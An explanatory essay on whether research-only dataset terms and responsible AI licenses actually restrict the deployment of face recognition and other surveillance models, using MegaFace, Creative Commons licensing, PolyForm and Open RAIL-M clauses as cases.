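# Whether research-only licenses and use restrictions limit the deployment of surveillance models

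## How a surveillance model is made and where restrictions attach

A perception model is an AI model that interprets images or video, for example by detecting, recognizing or tracking people. Police forces, border agencies, shops and phone makers use such models, and much of the underlying technology comes from published research. University and company laboratories collect photographs, train models on them, and often put both online for anyone to download. Many attach conditions to their use. A research-only term limits a dataset or model to research, usually non-commercial. A behavioral-use restriction forbids particular uses, such as law enforcement or military surveillance, whoever the user is. Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) are the best-known example of behavioral-use restrictions.

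Whether research-only licenses and use restrictions change what anyone deploys is an open question, and police use of surveillance models is growing. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the government plans a national rollout. Where a license could interfere depends on how the system is made.

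### Face recognition, step by step

Face recognition starts with a training set, a large collection of face photographs sorted by person. Researchers usually build one by scraping the web for pictures of each celebrity on a list. MS-Celeb-1M, a widely copied example, holds about 10 million images of 100,000 people. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) lists about half of it as noise.

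Engineers then train a neural network on these photographs to turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that can be compared with the embedding of another face. They adjust the network until pictures of the same person produce similar embeddings and pictures of different people produce very different ones. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds the weights can run it. The finished network can produce an embedding for any face, including that of someone who was not in the training set.

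The last step compares the new embedding with a gallery, the stored embeddings of known people. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the gallery holds Ana, with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and Ben, with (0.8, −0.6, 0), and a camera captures a face with embedding (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). All three lists have length 1, so their cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1, is the sum of the products:

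- Ana: 0.48 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0 = 0.768
- Ben: 0.48 × 0.8 − 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0 = 0.024

The operator also needs a threshold. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.35 for a prototype surveillance platform. At that threshold, Ana is a match and Ben is not. At 0.80, the system reports nobody, so it misses Ana if she is the passer-by.

Ben's score is typical. For one large model, Dai and colleagues found that half of all comparisons between different people scored below about 0.001, and 99.9 percent below about 0.15. The rare strangers who look alike are the problem, because a street camera makes so many comparisons. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition in London, shows that on January 6 in Ilford, officers compared roughly 18,285 passing faces with a watchlist of 16,843 people, or about 308 million pairs.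 A system that wrongly matched one pair in a million would have raised about 300 false alerts that day. The log lists twelve alerts at a threshold of 0.64, all correct, and seven arrests. (Different models use different scales, so the 0.64 in London can't be compared with the 0.35 in the prototype.) A model that is good enough to check one traveler against one passport photograph may therefore be useless for a watchlist.

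Police also search after the event, for example with a still from a shop camera. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces for an officer to check, and the list has a top entry even when the wanted person is not in the gallery. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) used this effect to choose lookalikes for photo lineups, using a publicly known face network to find the best-scoring wrong person in galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images.

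Person re-identification finds the same person in footage from different cameras, usually without using the face. It too can work by comparing embeddings, computed from the whole body. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) counted 150 papers on the technique from 2015 and almost 600 from 2019.

Object detection draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it as, for example, a car, dog, knife or person. It doesn't identify individual people, but surveillance systems rely on it heavily. Shabir and colleagues built their fire, knife, firearm and license-plate detectors on YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector that other people use for harmless tasks.

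### From online photographs to a street camera

The photographer, or whoever owns the rights, can publish a minor actor's publicity photo under a license that rules out, for instance, commercial reuse. The actor is not a party to that license.

Researchers then add the photograph to a dataset such as MS-Celeb-1M. They can publish dataset terms, which are conditions a person accepts to download the files. Research-only restrictions often appear in these terms. MS-Celeb-1M was so noisy that other researchers made cleaned versions. MS1MV2 keeps 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and MS1MV3 keeps about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. Each is a derivative, meaning anything made from a dataset or model, and each new publisher can repeat the original terms, change them or leave them out. License drift is the loss or loosening of conditions from one version to the next.

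One dataset can derive from another in ways that are harder to see than copying. WebFace260M, a set of 260 million images, took part of its list of names from MS-Celeb-1M. When Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M, its cleaned version, for the people in MS1MV3, their matching test flagged 82,783 of the 93,431. In a hand check of the test's flags on a different benchmark, only about 69 percent were correct. Even so, most of the people in MS1MV3 seem to reappear in WebFace42M. It is far from obvious that terms written for image files also cover a list of names.

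Next, someone trains a network and posts the weights. InsightFace, an open-source face analysis toolkit, offers networks trained on MS1MV3 and on Glint360K, a 17-million-image dataset that extends MS1MV2. Weights may come with a license, which sets out what a holder may do with them, and a model card, where developers list intended uses and may advise against others, including surveillance. The model card is only advice unless the license incorporates it.

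A developer then builds a product. Shabir and colleagues at the GIK Institute in Pakistan combined InsightFace, YOLOv8 and a plate reader into one operator dashboard, which handled four live camera streams on a single workstation. Three volunteers tried this research prototype and no police force runs it, but its parts were free to download. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through accounts (a hosted model), service terms apply, and the provider can close an account.

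Finally, the deployer (a police force, company or ministry) puts the system into use on real people. It signs a sales contract with the vendor, and unless it also downloaded something itself, that contract is the only document in the chain it has agreed to.

Not every deployed model is built from research datasets and code. POST lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia as the main suppliers to UK police forces, and Shabir and colleagues write that commercial systems train on private datasets orders of magnitude larger than those available to academics. A vendor that uses only its own photographs and code is not bound by research-only terms.

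### How much vision research ends in surveillance

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, uses patents to trace how computer vision research feeds into surveillance. It links more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A six-person team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line and coded what kind of data each technology extracts. They found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans, and 71 and 65 percent specifically extracted data about bodies or body parts. Only one paper and one patent dealt purely with non-human data. The rest referred to "objects" or "images" without specifying further.

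Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, described the result in a Trinity College Dublin statement as "pervasive and normalised surveillance". That reading depends on a broad definition. The hand coding counts pictures of homes, offices and roads as human data. For the full set of patents, Kalluri and colleagues counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of several dozen words, including "hand", "office", "street" and "purchase". They checked ten patents per word and dropped unreliable words, but a patent for a robot gripper with a "hand" could still be counted. By this measure, the share of patent-linked papers that were linked to surveillance patents rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s.

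Acharya and colleagues used a narrower definition, looking for six tasks such as face recognition, person re-identification and crowd counting. They found them in 5.5 percent of about 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They left out general-purpose work like object detection and call their count conservative. The two figures are compatible because the broader one measures what a technique can be used for, while theirs measures what its authors set out to do. A research group that wants to restrict its release has to choose between similar definitions. A ban on face recognition models would cover a small part of the field, while a ban on every technique useful for watching people would cover most of it.

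Neither figure counts deployments, because a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from an invention without requiring anyone to build it. In *Win, lose or draw?*, Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) asked US inventors what had become of their patents four to seven years after application. Of the 1,618 patents with a clear answer, 55 percent had come into commercial use. The sample leaned toward valuable inventions, so the share is probably lower among ordinary patents. Harford, He and Qiu (2026) note in *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization* that some firms collect patents mainly to deter rivals. Their example of an unused patent comes from Kodak, whose engineers patented a digital camera in the 1970s but whose managers kept it out of the product line.

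The patent data show that vision research and surveillance are closely connected, but they cannot show whether a license restriction ever hindered anyone. A patent that cites a paper uses at most an idea from it, while the terms on a dataset or a set of weights govern the files. An engineer can read the ArcFace paper, patent an improvement and train on private photographs without using any restricted files. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, note that tracing a technology to a specific end product is often impossible because the information is not public, so researchers rely on patents, military contracts or, in their own case, lists of conference sponsors.

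### What it means to constrain a deployment

A restriction constrains a deployment if it prevents the deployment, delays it, makes it less widespread or raises its cost. The evidence for this is always somewhat indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. A police force that would have bought a commercial product anyway is not constrained by a clause on a university dataset, even if it complies with the clause. But if a start-up spends a year photographing volunteers because its lawyers worried about the terms on a public dataset, those terms have constrained it, even if it eventually sells to the police.

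Five conditions have to hold for a restriction to have this effect:

1. Coverage: the terms cover the use. A ban on commercial use, for example, may or may not reach a police force, which sells nothing.
2. Survival downstream: the terms stay attached through every copy and derivative. From the actor's photograph to the street camera there are five handovers.
3. Legal force: the terms bind the deployer in law, and not only the researcher who once clicked "accept".
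4. Detection and action: someone notices a breach and can stop it.
5. Lack of a substitute: the deployer has no comparable model that is free of the restriction.

Since all five must hold at once, moderate weaknesses compound. If each held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in six. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the conditions are surely not independent.)

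Detection is difficult because the customers and their suppliers have little reason to publicize their dealings. Garcia and Katirai found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 percent of the 469 companies and institutes that sponsored the main vision conferences. About 30 percent of the sponsors with such ties did not disclose them themselves.

The fifth condition depends on what "comparable" means. Dai and colleagues collect published results for one network design. At a false match rate of one in ten thousand, it accepts 96.03 percent of same-person pairs after training on MS1MV2, 97.55 percent after Glint360K and 97.70 percent after WebFace42M. These results suggest that a developer who loses access to one dataset could switch to another with little loss of accuracy. But Dai and colleagues warn that such scores are inflated when test subjects also appear in the training data,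 and that the inflation varies by dataset. Whether a substitute is comparable also depends on the task. City Sentinel, a prototype, had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent in good light. If that rate applied to each passer-by, the Ilford operation would have produced nearly 400 false alerts, so a force that wants a live watchlist could not replace its commercial product with City Sentinel. A substitute also has to be unrestricted, but Glint360K extends MS1MV2, and WebFace42M has its own license.

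Voluntary compliance can replace the third and fourth conditions. A company with a reputation to protect or a cautious legal department may respect a term even if no court would enforce it against the company and nobody would detect a breach. The other three conditions must still hold for the restriction to limit deployment. A term must cover the company's use and apply to the copy it holds, and no unrestricted model of the same quality can be available, because the company could switch to that model and deploy as planned without breaking the term.

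## What "research-only" and "non-commercial" terms allow

Coverage, the first of the five conditions, depends on how the terms are worded, and most face datasets use similar wording. The University of Washington offered MegaFace, a large set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". The University of Maryland's *UMDFaces Dataset* is open for "non-commercial research purposes only", and Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in almost the same words. Microsoft (2016) headed its license for another set of celebrity faces "Non-Commercial Use Only".

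### What the words mean

"Research" describes an activity. Training a network to find out whether a new method works is research, but running that network at a train station every day is not. "Non-commercial" describes a purpose. A drug company's research is commercial, while a town's traffic cameras are neither commercial nor research. "Academic use", read strictly, describes the user, who has to belong to a university, but none of the four phrases above includes that term. The MegaFace terms, by contrast, allow use by staff of for-profit companies, as long as the employer is also bound by the terms.

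The seven clauses of the MegaFace terms define neither "research" nor "non-commercial". The best-known definition of "non-commercial" comes from Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose free licenses many Flickr users attach to their photographs. Its guidance, *NonCommercial interpretation*, says a use qualifies if it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This definition depends on the use rather than the type of organization, so a company's use of a photograph can be noncommercial and a charity's can be commercial.

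Other licenses instead list the organizations whose use counts as noncommercial. The *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0*, a standard software license listed by SPDX, permits use by any "public safety or health organization" and any "government institution", regardless of who funds the work. *PolyForm Noncommercial 2.0.0 pre.2* (Mitchell, 2025), a draft of the next version, keeps both groups but replaces "use by" them with "work on behalf of" them. Under that wording, a contractor that builds a camera system for a police force could argue that its paid work is noncommercial. PolyForm covers software and none of the face datasets here, but its drafters set out to define "noncommercial" precisely, and their definition permits police use.

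### Four users and one argument

Suppose four organizations download a research-only face dataset. A police laboratory uses it to compare methods of searching shop-camera footage. A surveillance company's scientists train a network on it and publish a paper. A vendor tests its finished product on the dataset and advertises the score. A state agency, which sells nothing, trains a model on the dataset and runs the model at railway stations.

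| User | Is it research? | Is it non-commercial? | Is the user academic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police laboratory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surveillance company that publishes papers | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Vendor that advertises a benchmark score | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| State agency that runs the model | No | Yes | No |

A strict university-only term would exclude all four. It would still admit academics who work for security agencies. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, describes a dataset that researchers at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs made by photographing students from an office window through a long-range lens. Its funders included IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the Special Operations Command. (Adam Harvey is an artist who traces where face datasets come from and who uses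 them.)

A university that releases faces under the usual terms may reason that people can use the data only for non-commercial research, so it will not serve surveillance. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. Whoever runs surveillance does it for commercial gain.
2. Research and surveillance work are different activities.
3. What a company learns in its research stays out of its products.
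4. Data can help a product only if engineers train the product on it.
5. People who accept the terms keep to them.

A non-commercial restriction doesn't stop the state agency from using a model for surveillance. Watching a railway station is not directed at payment or commercial advantage, so it passes the Creative Commons test, and PolyForm would permit it outright. A license that went no further than Microsoft's heading would not stop the agency either. Although "non-commercial" sounds like the stronger protection, it is the restriction to research that limits the agency, because training a model for daily use at stations isn't research.

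When a police laboratory compares search methods on a common dataset, it is doing research in the ordinary sense and surveillance work at the same time, because the whole purpose is better searches. The University of Washington, which made MegaFace, had this use in mind. Its press release *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016) illustrates one of the tests with investigators who have a single photograph of a suspect and search pictures from a subway platform or airport. A departmental post, *UW CSE's MegaFace Challenge shows bigger is better for facial recognition* (2016), lists identifying people in surveillance video as a possible application. A police laboratory that ran the test would have been doing roughly what the university described, and the force could then have bought whichever system did best without anyone breaking a term.

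When a company publishes papers, the weak point of research-only terms is the separation between its research and its products. SenseTime is a Chinese company whose technology has a documented role in monitoring the country's Uighur population. Hill and Krolik (2019) asked the company about MegaFace for the New York Times article *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, and its marketing chief answered that its researchers used the data only for academic purposes, because they need a common dataset to compare results. That may well be true, but a team that trains on a public dataset learns which network design and training recipe work best, and its colleagues can then repeat the recipe on private photographs. Harvey points to a 2018 paper in which SenseTime and another surveillance company, SenseNets, ran person re-identification experiments on DukeMTMC, footage of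 students at Duke University, and gave suspect tracking as an application.

It is hard to say whether a company laboratory's research is non-commercial. The Creative Commons definition depends on the primary purpose of the use, and the laboratory may publish to advance knowledge, recruit staff or impress customers. Companies tend to choose the reading that counts their research as non-commercial. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that IBM defended its set of Flickr faces as a research project rather than a commercial one.

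A vendor can benefit from a dataset without training on it, by using it to test a product. IntelliVision (2018), a video analytics company in California, announced that its face recognition product had scored over 93 percent on MegaFace, which put it second worldwide and first among products on the market. In the same press release, the company said that more than 4 million cameras ran its software and listed the US government as a customer. Nothing in the release suggests that IntelliVision trained on MegaFace. Using the score to advertise a product is about as close to "commercial advantage" as a use can get, although one could argue that running the test was research and that the press release only reported the result. Biometric Update, a trade news site, carried similar announcements from the Chinese internet companies Sogou and Tencent.

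Whether people keep to the terms they accept is a question of fact, and for MegaFace there are at least some records.

### MegaFace

In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, known as YFCC100M. Nearly all had Creative Commons licenses. The paper announcing it called the collection "free and legal to use". Because most of the licenses carry conditions, Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, blames that phrase for much of what came later. Yahoo's one safeguard was to distribute links instead of pictures, so that a photograph would drop out of the collection when its owner deleted it or made it private.

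In 2015 two computer scientists at the University of Washington, Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and Steve Seitz, and their students searched this collection for faces. They downloaded the pictures and passed on copies, which undid Yahoo's safeguard. They first used the pictures for a contest, assembling a million photographs of 690,572 people and asking developers to find the one picture that matched a given face among these "distractors". Google's FaceNet got 75 percent right on one test and the Russian company NtechLab got 73 percent on another. Some systems that had done well on small tests fell to 33 percent.

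The team then built a training set of about 4.7 million faces of 672,057 people, taken from 3,311,471 photographs by 48,383 Flickr users. Its stated aim was to help researchers compete with companies like Google and Facebook, whose image collections are far larger than most researchers have. According to Hill and Krolik, the researchers also valued the many pictures of children, because face recognition works poorly on them. The University of Washington listed Samsung, Google, Intel and the National Science Foundation among the funders.

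Apart from the research-only clause, the terms mostly protect the university. The researcher has to defend it against any claim arising from the use of the data, including claims over copyrighted pictures. Researchers may give colleagues access if the colleagues first accept the terms. The university can end anyone's access at any time, but the terms don't require the person to delete copies. They also don't mention the police, the military, surveillance or the people in the photographs. When Hill and Krolik requested access in 2019, they got it within a minute, so probably no one at the university examined the request.

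By mid-2016 more than 300 research groups were working with MegaFace, by the university's count. "Research group" was a broad term. Hill and Krolik name Google, Tencent, SenseTime and NtechLab among the contestants. Kashmir Hill also obtained the download records through a public-records request, and they name a wider circle. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, found requests from:

- police bodies, including Europol, the Danish National Police and the Turkish police
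- makers of surveillance equipment and software, including Hikvision, Huawei, SenseNets, SenseTime and StilSoft, a contractor to Russian security agencies
- military and intelligence bodies, including IARPA and the Military Technical Academy of Bucharest
- Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces

He adds four organizations from the New York Times reporting: the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel, the Chinese face recognition company Megvii, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

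A download request shows that somebody gave that name and affiliation and asked for the data under those terms. Access came so quickly that most requesters could probably get the files. The request doesn't show that they opened the files, trained anything on them or put the result into a product. A police officer might have wanted to check a vendor's advertised score or see what the dataset contained. Harvey is not always careful about this. His MegaFace page refers to download requests, but in *Origins and Endpoints* he writes that the records revealed the dataset was "used by" the Turkish police, Clearview's founder and others. The records support only the first wording. They also leave out anyone who got a copy from a colleague.

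Other evidence sometimes fills part of the gap. Clearview AI, like IntelliVision, advertised a test result to buyers, telling them that its system "rated 99.6% accurate using the industry-standard MegaFace test". That claim is about testing and isn't evidence that Clearview trained on MegaFace. For companies that publish, Harvey reads each paper to see whether the work would have needed the files, and leaves out papers that only cite the dataset or use a network someone else had trained on it. This is better evidence of use than a request for the files, though it doesn't cover unpublished work. NtechLab told Hill and Krolik that it had deleted MegaFace after the contest and had never trained "the main build" of its algorithm on the pictures. Outsiders can't check that, and a company may have other builds.

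Even confirmed use would not always breach the terms, and some of the most alarming names on the list may be among the most compliant users. If the Danish police unit ran a few experiments on MegaFace, for example, it did non-commercial research, as the terms require.

### What the photographers had allowed

The photographers had chosen their licenses before the university wrote any terms. Harvey looked up the license of every photograph in the MegaFace training set. Of the 3,311,471 photographs, 2,284,369 (69 percent) barred commercial use and 1,027,102 allowed it. The share is similar across Flickr. In Harvey's 2022 figures, 302 million items had a noncommercial condition, about 63 percent of everything on the site with a Creative Commons license or in the public domain. So the researchers probably did not select photographs by this condition, and relied on their own research-only clause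 to respect it.

The photographers may have expected more protection from their licenses. Nick Alt, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles whose pictures of children at a public event ended up in MegaFace, told Hill and Krolik that he had joined Flickr because it let him choose a noncommercial license, and that he would never have agreed to his photos being used for machine learning.

The licenses on all 3.3 million photographs also required credit to the photographer. The university's spokesman said that, to honor the licenses, each picture carried a number leading back to the photographer's Flickr account. Harvey doesn't count this as credit, and concludes that every commercial use of the dataset amounts to 3.3 million violations. But Creative Commons explains in a primer on AI training that its licenses require credit only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. If Creative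 Commons is right, Harvey's conclusion goes too far, because the university had to give credit when it shared the photographs, but a vendor that tests its product in private does not. The noncommercial condition might still apply to the vendor, because it covers every use that needs permission under copyright, whether public or private.

Many uses may not need the copyright holder's permission, because US law allows some copying as "fair use" and other countries have their own exceptions. Where an exception applies, the license, including its noncommercial condition, has no effect. Creative Commons notes that the person in the picture, who is not a party to the license, may have a separate right of publicity or personality.

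On March 13, 2019, a day after NBC News reported on IBM's dataset, Creative Commons' *Use and Fair Use* stated that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", to settle research ethics in AI or to regulate surveillance, and that public policy should address those issues. Creative Commons later clarified, as Harvey's *IBM DiF* (2021) recounts, that people may put Creative Commons images into machine learning datasets if they respect the license conditions. Its current advice, *CC License Guidance*, takes the same position and warns that a stricter license may get in the way of human readers without stopping AI developers. It tells photographers not to share their work if they want to be certain that no AI system uses it.

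MegaFace was one of many such datasets. Harvey lists eleven datasets for analyzing faces that were built mainly from Creative Commons photographs and used for tasks from recognizing people to guessing their ethnicity. COCO, the standard training set for object detection, also consists of Flickr pictures. Of its 59,144 photographs with the label "person", 57,245 had Creative Commons licenses. A 2016 briefing for US intelligence agencies identified COCO's categories for people, cars, trucks, backpacks and knives as relevant to their work, though hardly anyone thinks of it as a surveillance dataset.

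### A dataset with no license

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues' *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007) set the pattern for these collections. The University of Massachusetts team gathered 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people from the web, and for years almost everyone in face recognition reported a score on them. When Harvey checked in January 2022, the dataset had no terms of use. Strictly speaking, without a license no permission has been granted, and the news photographers keep whatever rights they had. But a company or an army that downloads the pictures doesn't breach any agreement with the university, because it never made one.

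The project's results page listed commercial systems alongside academic ones. Face++, a product of the surveillance company Megvii, appeared there in 2014 and Baidu in 2015. In a disclaimer added later, Huang and colleagues wrote that the dataset has very few children, no babies and relatively few women, and that poor lighting and extreme poses are rare. They added that scores for matching two photographs don't carry over easily to searches for one person among many. For these reasons, they wrote, they had published the dataset to help research and "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

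A vendor can ignore this warning without violating any terms. The warning still addresses the advertised benchmark score more directly than the MegaFace terms do, because it gives buyers reasons to discount the score. The research-only clause may have made IntelliVision's advertisement improper, but a customer could not have used it to judge whether 93 percent was good enough for a watchlist.

### What the terms were written to do

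Research-only terms are often criticized for failing to achieve goals they were not written to serve. Some licensors use them for ordinary business reasons. The PolyForm Project's *Why Adopt PolyForm* recommends its noncommercial license to people who want to allow free use for public benefit and keep the right to negotiate paid licenses. InsightFace likewise offers its face networks free for research and sells commercial licenses. A university has other reasons. It doesn't own the photographs, so it has to be careful about what it appears to permit, and it wants somebody else to be responsible for misuse. The vagueness of "non-commercial" does little harm for these purposes. Creative Commons deliberately kept its definition flexible and reports that actual conflicts over the meaning seem to be few.

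The terms prohibit some surveillance work. Training a commercial product on MegaFace is neither research nor non-commercial, and the terms bind the employer, so a company is responsible even if an engineer accepted them. A state agency that trains a model for its stations also breaches the terms, because they allow only research. Read literally, the photographers' licenses would restrict more. Creative Commons says that to follow the noncommercial condition, developers would have to avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the pictures to sharing the trained model.

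The Maryland terms are the strictest of those quoted here. They forbid users to sell the data, pass on copies or exploit it commercially, and extend the commercial ban to "any portion of derived data". Cropped or relabeled photographs are plainly derived data, but it is much less clear that a trained model's weights are.

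## What responsible AI licenses forbid

A behavioral-use restriction forbids specific uses of a model. A research-only term is broader. It keeps a state agency from running a model at railway stations, but it also keeps a hospital from using the model to detect patients who have fallen out of bed. A clause against law enforcement allows the hospital's use, as well as commercial uses unrelated to law enforcement. The clause can also forbid research that a research-only term allows, such as a police laboratory's comparison of search methods, because the purpose is law enforcement.

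A model card is weaker than a license. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with written descriptions, lists surveillance and facial recognition as "always out-of-scope", however well the model performs, but a user who ignores the card breaks no agreement. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, note that model cards have no explicit mechanism for enforcement. A license makes permission to use the files depend on its conditions, though courts may or may not uphold those conditions.

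### From source code to BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

McDuff and colleagues date the first proposal for such licenses to 2018. Several of the drafters later discussed its origins in a webinar. The Open Source Initiative's summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, mentions the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. In 2019 the drafters set up the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group, which published its first source code license that February under the name Responsible AI (2019).

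That license dealt with four areas: health care, criminal justice, computer-generated media and surveillance. Version 1.1 (Responsible AI, 2022) forbids users to detect or infer "aspects and/or features of an identity any person" [sic], such as name, address, race and location. Users may infer age and medical conditions only to make software or hardware more accessible. They also may not use people's faces to predict who is a criminal. So from the start, a researcher releasing face-matching code could choose a ready-made license with a section on surveillance.

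*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) made the academic case for these licenses, arguing that control over the use of neural networks was becoming more pressing as they changed from systems tailored to one domain into general tools.

The licenses became popular through models that generate text and images. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote one in May 2022 for BLOOM, its language model with 176 billion parameters. In August, BigScience adapted it into Open RAIL-M, a license that anyone can use for a model. "Open" means that the model is free and that users can modify, share and sell it as long as they keep the restrictions. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, came out under an edited version. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, the edits removed a duty to disclose that content is machine-made and a ban on impersonating people. Meta's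 Llama 2, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 followed with their own lists of forbidden uses. All of these are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights.

The source code license bans surveillance, but the later BLOOM license does not. Open RAIL-M has thirteen restrictions, and none of them mentions surveillance, faces or the military. Its drafters started from a language model, and its one clause on policing gives "text profiling" as an example.

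### The clauses that touch surveillance

The BigScience license forbids using a model "to generate or disseminate information" for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. Its main example is predicting that someone will commit fraud or another crime.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues put a web form for writing licenses online in March 2024, which they describe in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). A developer picks the type of license and what it covers (a model, source code or an application), and the form produces the text. Ten clauses are mandatory and fifteen optional. The mandatory law-enforcement clause is simpler than the earlier version. It bars any use "for purposes of administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes", whether or not that use generates information.

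Another mandatory clause forbids using personal information "to infer additional personal information" about an individual unless that person has given informed consent for a stated purpose and period. The drafters probably had in mind software that guesses someone's religion or health from other data, but the clause also fits face recognition quite well, since a photograph of a face is personal information and the name that the software finds is additional information.

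The mandatory military clause forbids only use "for weaponry or warfare". Developers can add a clause against military surveillance, "including any research or development relating to military surveillance". This is the only clause in the set that mentions surveillance, and it also covers research, which the usual terms on face datasets allow.

### A police force, a shop and an army drone unit

Whether police, shops and armies may use a model for surveillance depends heavily on the license that came with the model or code. A city police force might compare stills from street cameras with its arrest photographs. A shop might store the faces of people it suspects of theft and use software that alerts a guard when one of them walks in. An army unit might run a detector on drone video to find vehicles and people.

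| License | Police force | Shop | Army drone unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL source code license 1.1 | Forbidden | Forbidden if the alert reveals who the person is | Vehicles allowed, people unclear |
| Open RAIL-M | Probably forbidden | Unclear, but probably forbidden if the shop tells the police | Mostly allowed |
| License generator, mandatory clauses only | Forbidden | Probably forbidden without consent | Forbidden in war, unclear in peacetime |

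Under Open RAIL-M, a lawyer for the police could argue that the model generates no "information", only embeddings that other software compares. This is weak, because BigScience defines a model's output as the informational content that results from running it, and a ranked list of suspects is information in any ordinary sense. A better argument is that the examples in the clause concern predicting crimes, while face matching helps to find the person who committed one. The force would probably still lose, because "such as" normally introduces examples rather than limits. This second argument is much harder to make under the generator's wording.

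Both versions also cover police work that few people would object to. A police force might use a model to blur bystanders' faces before giving body-camera footage to a court. Read literally, the generator's clause forbids this as a use for the administration of justice. The RAIL Initiative advises anyone who wants an exception to ask the model's licensor, who can issue a separate license.

The shop is harder to classify, since a store guard isn't law enforcement in the usual sense. If the shop sends its matches to the police, it disseminates information for law enforcement, which Open RAIL-M probably forbids. If the guard only asks the customer to leave, the closest restriction is on uses that harm individuals because of their "online or offline social behavior". BigScience doesn't define "harm" or "social behavior", so it is unclear whether shoplifting is social behavior or whether being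 turned away from a supermarket is a harm. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, later added a definition of harm to its own version of the license.

The generator's clause on personal information fits better. The software uses a customer's face, without the customer's consent, to infer that this is the person the shop suspects of stealing in March. The shop could reply that it infers nothing and only recognizes people, as a guard with a good memory would, but this is not very convincing because the alert attaches a history to someone who would otherwise be a stranger. Nobody seems to have tested the clause on a case like this.

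Open RAIL-M barely restricts the army unit. The use must be lawful, and the ban on harming people for their known or predicted characteristics might cover some kinds of targeting, more or less by accident. A drone that only watches a road breaches no obvious term. The older source code license has no military clause either, but it forbids users to detect features of identity, including location "at any geographical level". Using a drone to find a person on foot might therefore breach it, though finding a truck would not.

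The license generator's ban on weaponry and warfare rules out use in armed drones, and probably in wartime reconnaissance. It may not cover peacetime border patrols or military exercises. The optional clause on military surveillance would settle both cases, but few developers have chosen it.

### Passing the restrictions on

RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that bans certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model, or something made from it, to include at least the same restrictions. "Copyleft" software licenses similarly require modified versions to stay under the same terms, but a RAIL passes on only the restrictions, and redistributors can otherwise choose their own terms.

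A start-up might download a person detector under Open RAIL-M, fine-tune it (continue its training) on street video and sell it to a security firm, which installs it in a shop. The start-up must put the license's thirteen restrictions in its contract with the security firm and provide a copy of the license. The security firm must do the same with the shop. On paper, the deployer therefore signs a document containing the restrictions, which rarely happens with dataset terms. Companies may not follow the rule in practice.

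BigScience made the duty hard to avoid by technical means. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. If the start-up runs the detector on a million pictures and trains its own network to reproduce the results, that network counts as a derivative, because the definition includes any model built from the original's outputs to perform similarly. The duty does not cover the training data or the source code, so it does not apply to a company that studies the code and trains a model on its own labels.

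BigCode relaxed the requirements on form by letting its users replace the restrictions with similar ones that serve the same purpose. Users may also put the restrictions in the product documentation if the sales contract requires customers to follow it, so a ban on police use might appear only in the manual.

Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who also drafted the new PolyForm license, examines the wording of the duty in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. BigScience tells each distributor to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision", and Mitchell points out that this is a duty to make them enforceable, not a duty to enforce them. It is also unclear who could enforce them. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He doesn't know whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience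 could sue the other company if it did nothing.

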